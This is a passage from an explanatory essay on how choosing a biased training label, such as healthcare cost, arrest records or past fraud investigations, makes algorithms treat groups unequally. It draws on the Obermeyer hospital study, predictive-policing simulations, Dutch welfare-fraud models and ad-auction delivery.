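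REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* uses this study as a worked example and summarises its technical details. Each model was a lasso, a form of linear regression that gives unhelpful inputs a weight of zero. Each used 149 inputs from the previous year, again without race. The researchers trained the models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They kept all of each patient's data in the same part, so that no model was tested on a patient it had been trained on.

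The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give each group's share of total costs and total illness among the test patients.

| What the model predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
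| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The two new models share their data, inputs and method, so only the label can explain the difference. The right baseline is 14.1 percent rather than the commercial algorithm's 17.7 percent, because the manufacturer trained its algorithm on national data.

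Each model is best at finding what its label describes, but not by a wide margin. A health system that switched from total cost to chronic conditions would select patients who account for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent, and 14.8 percent of chronic conditions instead of 10.5 percent. The racial make-up of the selected group varies far more than predictive performance does, so a developer who compared the three labels only on performance could find any of them defensible and easily miss the racial difference.

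How biased a cost label is depends on which costs it includes. The model for avoidable cost also predicts spending, but the group it selects is 21.0 percent Black. This is consistent with the pattern of spending, since emergency visits are one of the few categories in which Black patients have higher costs.

Changing the label may not remove the whole gap. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released synthetic data, which cover 48,784 patient-years. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the actual number. On average, the predicted number was 1.35 and the actual number was 1.36, but the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'.

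They sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories and found that the gap arises in two ways. First, Black patients were more often among the very sick, whose illness the score underestimated in general. In a group whose typical members had hypertension and many earlier conditions, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions. This affected white patients too, but the group contained 49 percent of Black patient-years and only 33 percent of white ones. Second, the score underestimated illness more in Black patients than in white patients with similar histories, by 0.61 conditions within the same group.

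Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the label. Predicting conditions instead of cost shrank the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving a gap of 0.13 that was barely distinguishable from zero. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men, a fault that an audit of race alone would miss. The model trained on health did not show this gap. All of these figures come from synthetic records, so they support the original findings but add no evidence from new patients.

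### How much doctors corrected

A high score alone did not enrol a patient. Doctors made decisions about the patients the hospital referred to them, and eligibility also depended on practical matters such as a patient's primary-care practice and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Patients were enrolled in about 1.3 percent of patient-years, less than half of the 3 percent above the threshold for automatic identification. People therefore had a chance to correct the score's mistakes.

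Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 19.2 percent of those who enrolled (or 18.2 percent, according to the paper's table of descriptive statistics). A hospital that compared enrolment with its patient population would have found Black patients over-represented and might have concluded that the programme favoured them. It would have found the shortfall only by comparing enrolment with how sick the patients were.

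To isolate the effect of doctors' discretion, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment without it. They kept the actual enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but chose patients at random within the percentile. The simulated group was 18.3 percent Black, so human judgement and other unobserved factors added only 0.9 percentage points to the Black share of actual enrolment. The researchers conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, because the reported P value for the difference is 0.83, so chance could easily account for it.

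They then tried other ways of filling the same number of places:

| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score percentile | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each score percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

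Keeping the commercial score but choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent. Doctors had information about their own patients, so in principle they could have made a correction of this size. But a doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot easily see that equally scored patients elsewhere are sicker.

The last column shows a problem with the system that is not specific to race. The people who enrolled had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions. The same number of people chosen by predicted conditions would have had 7.6 percent, and about 70 percent of them would have been white. The programme was therefore missing many very sick white patients too. Some of this difference may not be due to the score, because the simulations can't account for patients who were ineligible or turned the programme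 down.

These enrolment records are stronger evidence than the swap simulation that people got different treatment, because they show who actually got a place. They show that human review did little to undo the pattern in the scores.

### Limits of the study

All of the detailed evidence comes from one academic hospital. According to the REFORMS checklist, the researchers didn't argue that its patients resemble those of other large health systems, give figures for missing data, or say whether they excluded anyone. The manufacturer later reproduced the main finding on national data from about 3.7 million insured patients, which largely resolves the doubt about the score. It is still unclear how doctors elsewhere respond to the score, since other hospitals may use different thresholds or give doctors more say.

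The main comparison also covers only two groups, with results for patients of other races in a supplement. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever else they reported, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the study doesn't cover uninsured people, whose spending may understate their needs even more.

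A more fundamental limit is that the measure of illness counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, as at the invented hospital, the count would miss some of their illness, and the true gap would be larger than 4.8 to 3.8 conditions. The retrained model has the same weakness because it predicts recorded conditions, so 26.7 percent may be less than the Black share that a perfect measure of need would produce. The count also weights every condition equally, so depression adds as much to it as heart failure.

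The blood tests and blood pressure readings are a useful second check because they don't depend on a diagnosis, and the claims data that the algorithm used do not appear to include them. They do still depend on a visit to a doctor. If doctors tended to test Black patients only when those patients were already unwell, the averages would exaggerate the difference in health, whereas underdiagnosis would understate it. Since the count of conditions and all five measures of severity agree, measurement errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

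The assumption that the sickest patients benefit most is harder to defend with these data. Some people may be so ill that better coordination of their care changes little, while someone with a single badly controlled condition might gain a great deal. If so, a programme that predicted illness perfectly would also help the wrong people. Obermeyer and colleagues give a reason to think the assumption roughly holds for these patients. People with severe diabetes risk catastrophic complications if their blood sugar stays high, and closer supervision could help them lower it. This is a plausible argument about how the programme ought to work, but it is not evidence that it does.

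The researchers ruled out a large effect of the programme on that year's health measures, so there is little evidence of a quick benefit. But so few patients were enrolled that a real benefit to them might not show up in the averages. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how much the programme helps patients at each level of illness, which the audit did not attempt.

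## What happened to patients, and what changing the label fixed

The audit supports the first three of the four links. Cost diverged from illness, the score predicted cost, and the hospital enrolled fewer Black patients than if it had chosen people by predicted illness. The audit did not show the fourth link, that anyone became sicker because they were not enrolled.

Obermeyer and colleagues rely on earlier work to judge the value of a place in a care-management programme. They write that these programmes are "widely considered effective at improving outcomes and satisfaction while reducing costs". Whether the patients who missed out lost a health benefit depends on whether that opinion is right.

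### Do care-management programmes help?

The best-known test took place in Camden, New Jersey, where the non-profit Camden Coalition sends nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit patients after they leave hospital. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers randomly assigned 800 patients with repeated hospital stays to the programme or to usual care. The results came out in 2020, the year after the audit. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the programme group and 61.7 percent of the usual-care group were readmitted. The confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of nearly 8, so the trial rules out a large reduction in readmissions but not a small one.

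The trial also suggests why such programmes could have gained a reputation for working. In the programme group, the chance of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. It fell by a similar amount in the comparison group. Programmes like this enrol people when they are doing unusually badly, and many would have improved anyway, which is called regression to the mean. In a before-and-after study with no comparison group, the whole improvement would have looked like the programme's effect.

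Two later analyses make the Camden result less bleak. Finkelstein, Cantor and Gubb (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, linked 561 of the participants to records from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Two weeks after discharge, the programme had raised the share of patients who had seen a doctor or clinic by 15 percentage points. The increase came mostly from primary care and some of it lasted a year, but the extra care didn't keep patients out of hospital.

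The other analysis, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), is by Yang, Wiest and colleagues, some of whom work for the Coalition. They suspected that the average hid a benefit to patients who participated fully, so they used information collected before randomisation to estimate how likely each patient was to engage. Among the 20 percent most likely to engage, 19.0 percent of the programme group were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 31.2 percent of the comparison group. The 180-day rate, the trial's original measure, still showed no significant difference. The comparison is fair because the same rule selected patients from both groups, but the subset had only 156 patients and the researchers tried several cut-offs and outcomes, so I'd treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

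The patients most likely to engage had more lung disease, kidney disease and complicated diabetes than the average participant, but fewer recent hospital stays. If the result holds up, recent hospital use poorly predicts who will benefit.

Other randomised trials have had mixed results. *Impact of Complex Care Management on Spending and Utilization* (Powers, Modarai and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial of a programme run by CareMore Health in Memphis. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (Rowe, Gulla and colleagues, 2022) reports on one at Mass General Brigham, a large academic health system in Massachusetts. Medical Xpress' *Addressing social needs may cut hospitalizations* (2022) describes a much larger trial in Contra Costa County, California. *Ambulatory Intensive Care for Medically Complex Patients at a Health Care Clinic* reports on the SUMMIT trial at a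 clinic for people experiencing homelessness.

| Programme | Patients analysed | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Camden | 782 patients with repeated hospital stays | No significant change in readmissions within 180 days |
| Memphis | 198 Medicaid patients | Spending 37% lower and days in hospital 59% fewer, with no significant change in emergency visits |
| Mass General Brigham | 131 Medicaid patients | Monthly costs rose by $1,933 less per patient, with no significant change in admissions or emergency visits |
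| Contra Costa | 57,972 enrolments of Medicaid patients | Hospital admissions 11% lower and emergency visits about 4% lower |
| SUMMIT | Patients with complex illnesses at one clinic | No fewer admissions or emergency visits, but better self-reported health and social functioning |

The largest savings come from the smallest trials, and the estimates are imprecise. In Memphis, the confidence interval for the yearly saving per patient ran from $550 to $14,914. The Contra Costa estimate is more reliable because the trial was large, but the effect was modest. The savings covered only 17 percent of the programme's cost in its first year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Health system's social needs program reduced utilization*.

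Evidence from outside randomised trials can look more favourable. *Effective Care Management by Next Generation Accountable Care Organizations* (2020) links a programme for Medicare patients with 21.2 percent fewer hospital admissions, but this is only an association. Powers and colleagues write that systematic reviews and large evaluations have found no consistent effect on health, spending or emergency and hospital care. They also cite a 2018 survey in which 96 percent of accountable care organisations (groups of providers that share responsibility for the cost and quality of care) had such a programme. So Obermeyer and colleagues described professional opinion fairly, but professionals were more confident in these programmes than the evidence justified.

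Most of these trials measure success by spending or hospital use, which are proxies for health. A patient may cost less because she is healthier or because she is getting less care, and the same ambiguity biased the risk score. Measuring only hospital use can also miss a benefit. In the SUMMIT trial, patients said their health had improved, but admissions and emergency visits showed no benefit.

### How much patients may have lost

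None of these programmes closely matches the one in the audit. Most of the audited hospital's patients had commercial insurance, while the trials focused on poorer people, many of whom had unstable housing, addictions or mental illness. In Camden, 95 percent of participants had no job. The trial programmes also tended to offer more services, including home visits and help with benefits.

The Mass General Brigham trial may be the closest in setting to the 2019 paper. That paper does not name its hospital, but three of its four authors had posts at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. But Rowe and colleagues let the comparison group use the system's ordinary care-management programme, and about a quarter of those patients engaged with it. Their trial therefore measured what a more intensive programme added, rather than what patients lose without any programme.

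A rough calculation shows that the harm to Black patients depends heavily on how much each place in the program helped. The audited hospital enrolled patients in 1.3 percent of about 100,000 patient-years, or about 1,300 places over three years. Black patients had 19.2 percent of the places and would have had 29.2 percent if the hospital had chosen people by predicted illness, a difference of about 130 places. If each place prevented 0.32 hospital admissions a year, the reduction in Memphis, Black patients had about 42 more admissions than they would have had under the fairer rule. If the places had no more effect on admissions than Camden's did, the number is close to zero.

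The Memphis figure is probably too high for this hospital, because the Memphis patients had averaged almost seven days in hospital in the previous year. The 130 places would also have come from other patients, who would have lost any benefit the programme gave them. Better selection improves health overall only if the sicker patients gain more from a place than the patients they replace, which is plausible, but neither the audit nor the trials establish it.

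### What the 84 percent measures

There is firmer evidence that a new label can reduce the bias in the score. The manufacturer repeated the audit on its national data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients, after accounting for their scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a repair together. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. (Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a magazine page that includes an account of the study, gives 86 percent, but the two counts imply 84.)

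This percentage measures how much less the score understated Black patients' recorded illness. It does not measure changes in who got a place or in anyone's health. The total excess could also have fallen by a large amount while falling less near the threshold for enrolment, where the score matters most.

The test also somewhat favors the new label. According to Chicago Booth, the health part of the index predicted the number of active chronic conditions, and the researchers used the same count to measure the remaining bias. Any illness that doctors had failed to diagnose would be missing from both the label and the test, so this would not be a complete audit under *RISED*, the evaluation framework that requires a measure of need independent of the training label.

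The experiment also does not show that the repair reached any hospital, since the 84 percent figure comes from a prototype. In October 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an unpaid collaboration to develop a better predictor, with the goal of including the improvements in a future version of the algorithm.

### The response from regulators and the company

The study did not name the software, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. On 25 October 2019, the state's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), they told the company to investigate and either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They argued that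 relying on past spending favoured white patients, who had had better access to care. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The audit did find this, but the researchers objected to using predicted cost to decide who needed care. The Star Tribune describes Impact Pro as a product for assessing patients' health risks, so the company was defending the model as a predictor of cost while hospitals were relying on it to identify who needed care.

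The company also called the score "just one of many data elements" in selecting patients, and said that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered one medical centre's use of the tool, and that good practice combines several kinds of information. This is a reasonable caution about other hospitals, but doctors at the audited one also saw information from patients' records, and their choices barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

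Federal rules address the organisations that use such tools. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The proposal barred health organisations covered by the law from discriminating through clinical algorithms on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The department finalised a version of the rule in 2024. The biased score did not use race, so a hospital can't rely on leaving race out of a model to meet a standard like this and has to examine the label.

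### How to audit a label

Other programmes have used cost to choose patients. In Memphis in 2017, patients first needed high past spending, a high score on a model that predicted cost, or a nomination from their care team. They also had to have several chronic conditions or frequent hospital or emergency visits. This second requirement checked for need, but a sick patient with low past and predicted costs could meet the first only if her care team nominated her.

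Contra Costa's model predicted a different label, avoidable hospital and emergency use, according to *Conceptualizing the effective mechanisms of a social needs case management program*. This label is closer to what a programme might prevent, but it still depends on how people use care.

An audit of any such label starts with a written statement of the target. "The patients who would benefit most from extra help", "the sickest patients" and "the most expensive patients" are three different targets, and a hospital that hasn't chosen one can't tell whether its label is good.

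The auditor then compares the scores with several outcomes, separately for each group, especially near the threshold where decisions change. If groups with equal scores have equal costs but different levels of illness, as in the 2019 study, the model predicts its label well and the label is probably the problem. If their costs also differ, the model predicts even its label poorly, and better data or a better model may help.

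If the label is at fault, the next step is to retrain the model on a different label and change nothing else, as in the 2019 experiment. A hospital can make the earlier comparisons with its own records, but it needs the manufacturer's help to retrain a commercial product. The last step is to test the new model on patients it was not trained on, using a measure of need that is not part of the new label. Because doctors and eligibility rules also affect who gets a place, the hospital should check enrolment as well as scores.

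Gulamali and colleagues propose AEquity, a quicker way to compare labels that needs only a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The method tracks how the network's errors fall as it trains on data from more patients, and uses that curve to estimate how large a sample the network would need to learn the patterns in each group. If the network needs very different sample sizes for Black and white patients with the same label, the label may be identifying different kinds of people in the two groups.

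They tried this on 1,024 patients from the 2019 case. When the label was total cost, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed a sample about 1.4 times as large as the other. The difference was also significant when the label was avoidable cost, but it was indistinguishable from zero when the label was active chronic conditions. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with all three labels, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

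Researchers can also use the method to compare versions of the same outcome. In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller difference between Black and white participants when the label was death within five years than when it was death within one year. The five-year label was therefore the better of the two, but it did not eliminate the difference.

AEquity can't establish that a label tracks need. A network might learn two groups equally easily even if one is sicker, and if doctors underdiagnose one group, the records AEquity relies on will be incomplete. Its result for healthcare costs also shows a bias that researchers already knew about, and didn't come from testing a tool that hospitals were using in 2025.

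## Arrest records, fraud investigations and ad clicks as proxies

Hospital bills are a biased label because equally sick patients received different amounts of care. In policing and welfare enforcement, the institution that uses the prediction also produces much of the data used as the label. A drug offence enters police records only if somebody reports it or an officer finds it, and a welfare department usually finds a mistake in a claim by investigating the claimant. The records therefore depend partly on where officials looked. This is still label-choice bias, but each decision about where to look can also change the data used for the next one.

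### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B because earlier patrols favoured A. In each round, the department sends its patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds 10 more. It would have found 10 in district B too, but it never goes there.

| Rounds completed | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
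|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 5 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 30 | 360 | 40 | 90% |

As with the hospital's cost predictions, checking the forecasts against new records would reveal no fault, because every new record comes from A.

The loop depends on how the department uses the counts. If it divided its patrols in proportion to past records, it would find 6 offences in A and 4 in B. A's share would stay at 60 percent, so the original error would persist without growing.

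### The Oakland simulation

PredPol was one of the largest American vendors of software that forecasts where crime will happen. Its algorithm draws on models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It assigns each area a background rate of crime, and each recorded offence temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. The company's founders called the algorithm race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

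Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what this algorithm would do with drug crime records from Oakland, California. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

Estimated drug use followed population density, because rates of use were fairly even across Oakland. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents as in the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They concluded that such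 software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

In a second simulation, police discovered 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those extra offences went back into the data. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted areas grew faster than without the extra offences. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop is possible but not how strong a real one would be.

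The Oakland police weren't using the algorithm, so *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a post on the study from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), discusses what would have happened if they had. The post also makes clear that the comparison assumes people commit drug offences where they live. If many people buy or use drugs elsewhere, some of the concentration in the police records could be real, though it would take a lot of travel to explain a 200-fold difference. Lum later explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified its description of them.

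Drug offences also suit the argument unusually well, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. Residents report many other crimes, and Lum and Isaac acknowledge that nobody knows how the biases in those reports and in police patrols balance out.

PredPol's founders responded with their own study in Los Angeles. According to the news outlet The Markup (2021), they found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts on that measure. It doesn't show that either was fair, because human analysts often work from the same records, and arrest records leave out offences that police missed elsewhere.

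### When the loop runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when such a loop gets out of control. Its model has one officer and two districts. Each morning, the officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its number of recorded offences. If she finds a crime, she adds it to that district's count. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that she discovers crime at its true rate wherever she goes.

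Let n be a district's count so far and λ the chance that a visit uncovers a crime. The probability that the next discovery comes from district A is

n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The true share of crime in A is λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B). The earlier expression differs because it also contains the counts, which reflect how often the officer has visited each district.

If the districts' crime rates are equal, they cancel out and only the counts affect where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of patrols then settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts. If those counts are 60 and 40, A's share averages 60 percent and usually settles between about 50 and 70 percent, so the department never learns that the districts have the same crime rate.

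If the crime rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually spends all her time in one district. With rates of 10 and 11 percent in the two districts, the second should get 52.4 percent of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. Each visit there is slightly more likely to find crime, which leads to more visits, and nothing in the model stops the process.

Reports from residents do stop the runaway effect, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues show that if such reports also count, patrols settle at a share that is closer to the correct one but still wrong. The error is small in the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, where their formula gives the second district 53.6 percent of patrols when reports and discoveries have equal weight. The full runaway effect therefore requires either a department that relies almost entirely on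 what its own officers find or residents' reports that are badly skewed, which the formula assumes they are not.

The researchers also ran simulations with the Oakland data, comparing the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, to a randomly chosen area with 7. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 61 percent of the patrols, but the model sent it all of them when it used only discovered crime. When the researchers replaced the simple model with PredPol's own algorithm, the results varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the right share.

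Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If police go to district A on 90 percent of days and to district B on 10 percent, the department ignores 90 percent of what they discover in A and 10 percent of what they discover in B. Equal crime rates in the two districts then produce equal numbers of new records. In the simulations, this brought the average forecasts close to the true rates, though PredPol's remained noisy. The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search people more readily in one district, its records will still be inflated, and the researchers warn that their solution may fail.

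There is good evidence that police records of drug crime in Oakland diverge from actual offending, and the algorithm is designed to predict those records. The policing case therefore establishes the first two of the four links. The Oakland research only simulates the third and doesn't test the fourth. Lum and Isaac also describe a real case from Chicago, where a police commander warned a 22-year-old man, Robert McDaniel, not to commit further crimes. He had no violent record, but a forecast had put him on a list of about 400 people. That list came from a different system than the one studied in Oakland, and one case isn't enough to tell how often such lists single out the wrong people.

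### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model selected about 1,000 people a year, using 315 pieces of information about each recipient, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, most of the data behind it.

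*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a Lighthouse and WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the model's label came from 12,707 earlier investigations. About half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent of recipients whom the city investigated at random. The label also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form, so a model trained on it may learn to identify people who struggle with the paperwork.

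The city had chosen those 12,707 people in several ways, including random checks, anonymous tips and sweeps of particular groups. Selecting people this way can create a false pattern even if every investigation reaches the right conclusion. Suppose 20 percent of both men and women break a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It also investigates 1,000 women, 500 at random and 500 based on tips that are right 60 percent of the time. It finds 100 violations in the first group and 300 in the second. The violation rate in the data is then 20 percent for men and 40 percent for women. Rotterdam wouldn't say how it had selected the people in its data, so outsiders can't tell whether, or how much, this distorted the data.

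The data on young people was a clearer problem. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was still the most important factor in the score, and being young raised the score.

To test the effect of a characteristic, Lighthouse made two copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic and scored both. When everyone was recorded as speaking Dutch poorly, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when everyone was recorded as speaking it well. When the reporters combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. These tests show which traits the model responded to, but they were a harsher test than real cases would be because they sometimes produced unlikely people, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child.

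A higher rate of flags doesn't prove a higher rate of wrongful flags, since the groups might differ in how often they break the rules. To settle this, Lighthouse needed to know which people in the data had committed violations, and the city refused to disclose that. So nobody has shown that the model wrongly flagged migrants or mothers more often than others. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had already suspended the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's audit office.

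There is better evidence that the model led to many investigations that found no violation. According to internal documents, it was only 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would have raised that share from about 21 to about 32 percent, and roughly two in three of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Random selection would have led to even more innocent people being investigated for each violation found, though it would have spread the burden evenly.

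Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes the investigation of Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the algorithm selected in 2021. Investigators asked why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and took more than five months to clear her. She said that the city's two investigations of her, one of which predated the algorithm, had driven her to suicidal thoughts. The article also describes a man whom the city wrongly penalised €6,000, which he recovered after two court appeals. He had a high score, but the city investigated him as part of a check on single men, so his loss is evidence about the welfare system, not the model.

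The Rotterdam case establishes the second and third links, because the model learned to predict recorded violations and officials investigated people because of its scores. The first link is likely but has not been measured, since the city withheld the outcomes. Credible individual accounts support the fourth, but there is no estimate of how many people were worse off than they would have been under the city's other methods.

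### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select which new welfare applications needed further review. It used only 15 pieces of information, excluding gender, nationality and age. Its designers consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients, but the council opposed the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, traces the project from its start in 2019 to its end.

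The model still learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Its label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

In Amsterdam, unlike Rotterdam, outsiders could examine wrongful flags. The city tried the first version of the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff then checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The city also ran Lighthouse's tests on its private data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

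| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The results differ because staff had judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating, about 60 percent compared with 47 percent, as the table implies. The city therefore had to choose a measure, and it chose the second so that each group would bear a similar share of mistaken flags.

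The city then retrained the model with different weights. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with other nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't deserved investigation. This removed most of the difference by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

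In mid-2023, Amsterdam ran the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the ones that needed investigation. Lighthouse attributed the extra flags to a threshold set too low, but couldn't explain why the bias had reversed. The city stopped the project that November.

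A wrong flag did not always lead to a wrongful investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry for Smart Check, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. Some wrongly flagged applicants may therefore have lost only time. All the error rates rely on staff judgements of which applications deserved attention, so a prejudice that the staff shared would not appear in them.

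Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which is rare. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The city went back to relying on caseworkers when it abandoned the model.

The Amsterdam pilot establishes the second link and part of the third, because live applications received different treatment and a difference in errors was measured. It doesn't settle the first link, because the only check on the label was more human judgement. It also doesn't show that applicants were worse off than they would have been with caseworkers alone.

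The evidence on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal has the opposite gap. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. These harms make the fourth link clear, but Lighthouse notes that a machine-learning model was only one of the ways officials chose parents to investigate, and that the extent of its role remains unclear. The scandal therefore can't be attributed entirely to a badly chosen label.

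### How an auction can skew who sees a job

Online advertising produces unequal treatment by a different process. Welfare and policing models rank people for scrutiny, while an ad system distributes something people may want, such as news of a job. Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform instantly auctions the space to advertisers who want to reach that user. The platform often considers each ad's likely relevance as well as the advertiser's bid.

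Suppose an employer offers $1 per click for a job ad, and the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. If that chance is 3 percent for men and 2 percent for women, the employer's bid is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If a shop bids 2.5 cents to show its ad to anyone, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every one for women, even though the predicted chance of a click is two-thirds as high for women. Real auctions have many bidders and varying bids, so the split would be less extreme, but competition can turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an ad.

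The job ad can also go only to men when men and women are equally likely to click. This happens if everyone has a 3 percent chance of clicking, but the shop will pay 4 cents to reach a woman and only 2 cents to reach a man. Neither the employer nor the platform has to instruct the system to favour men.

*Algorithmic Bias?*, by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, reports a field test in 191 countries of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser told the system to show the ad to both men and women. The system showed it to 20 percent more men than women, according to a summary from the Lazaridis Institute, and the gap was larger among younger people. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to the high price of reaching younger women, a group that many advertisers compete for. A system that simply minimized the cost of each view would therefore show the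 ad to more men.

### The Facebook experiments

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of ad prices from the effect of Facebook's predictions. They spent a little over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which got millions of views, and varied one element at a time while keeping the target audience the same.

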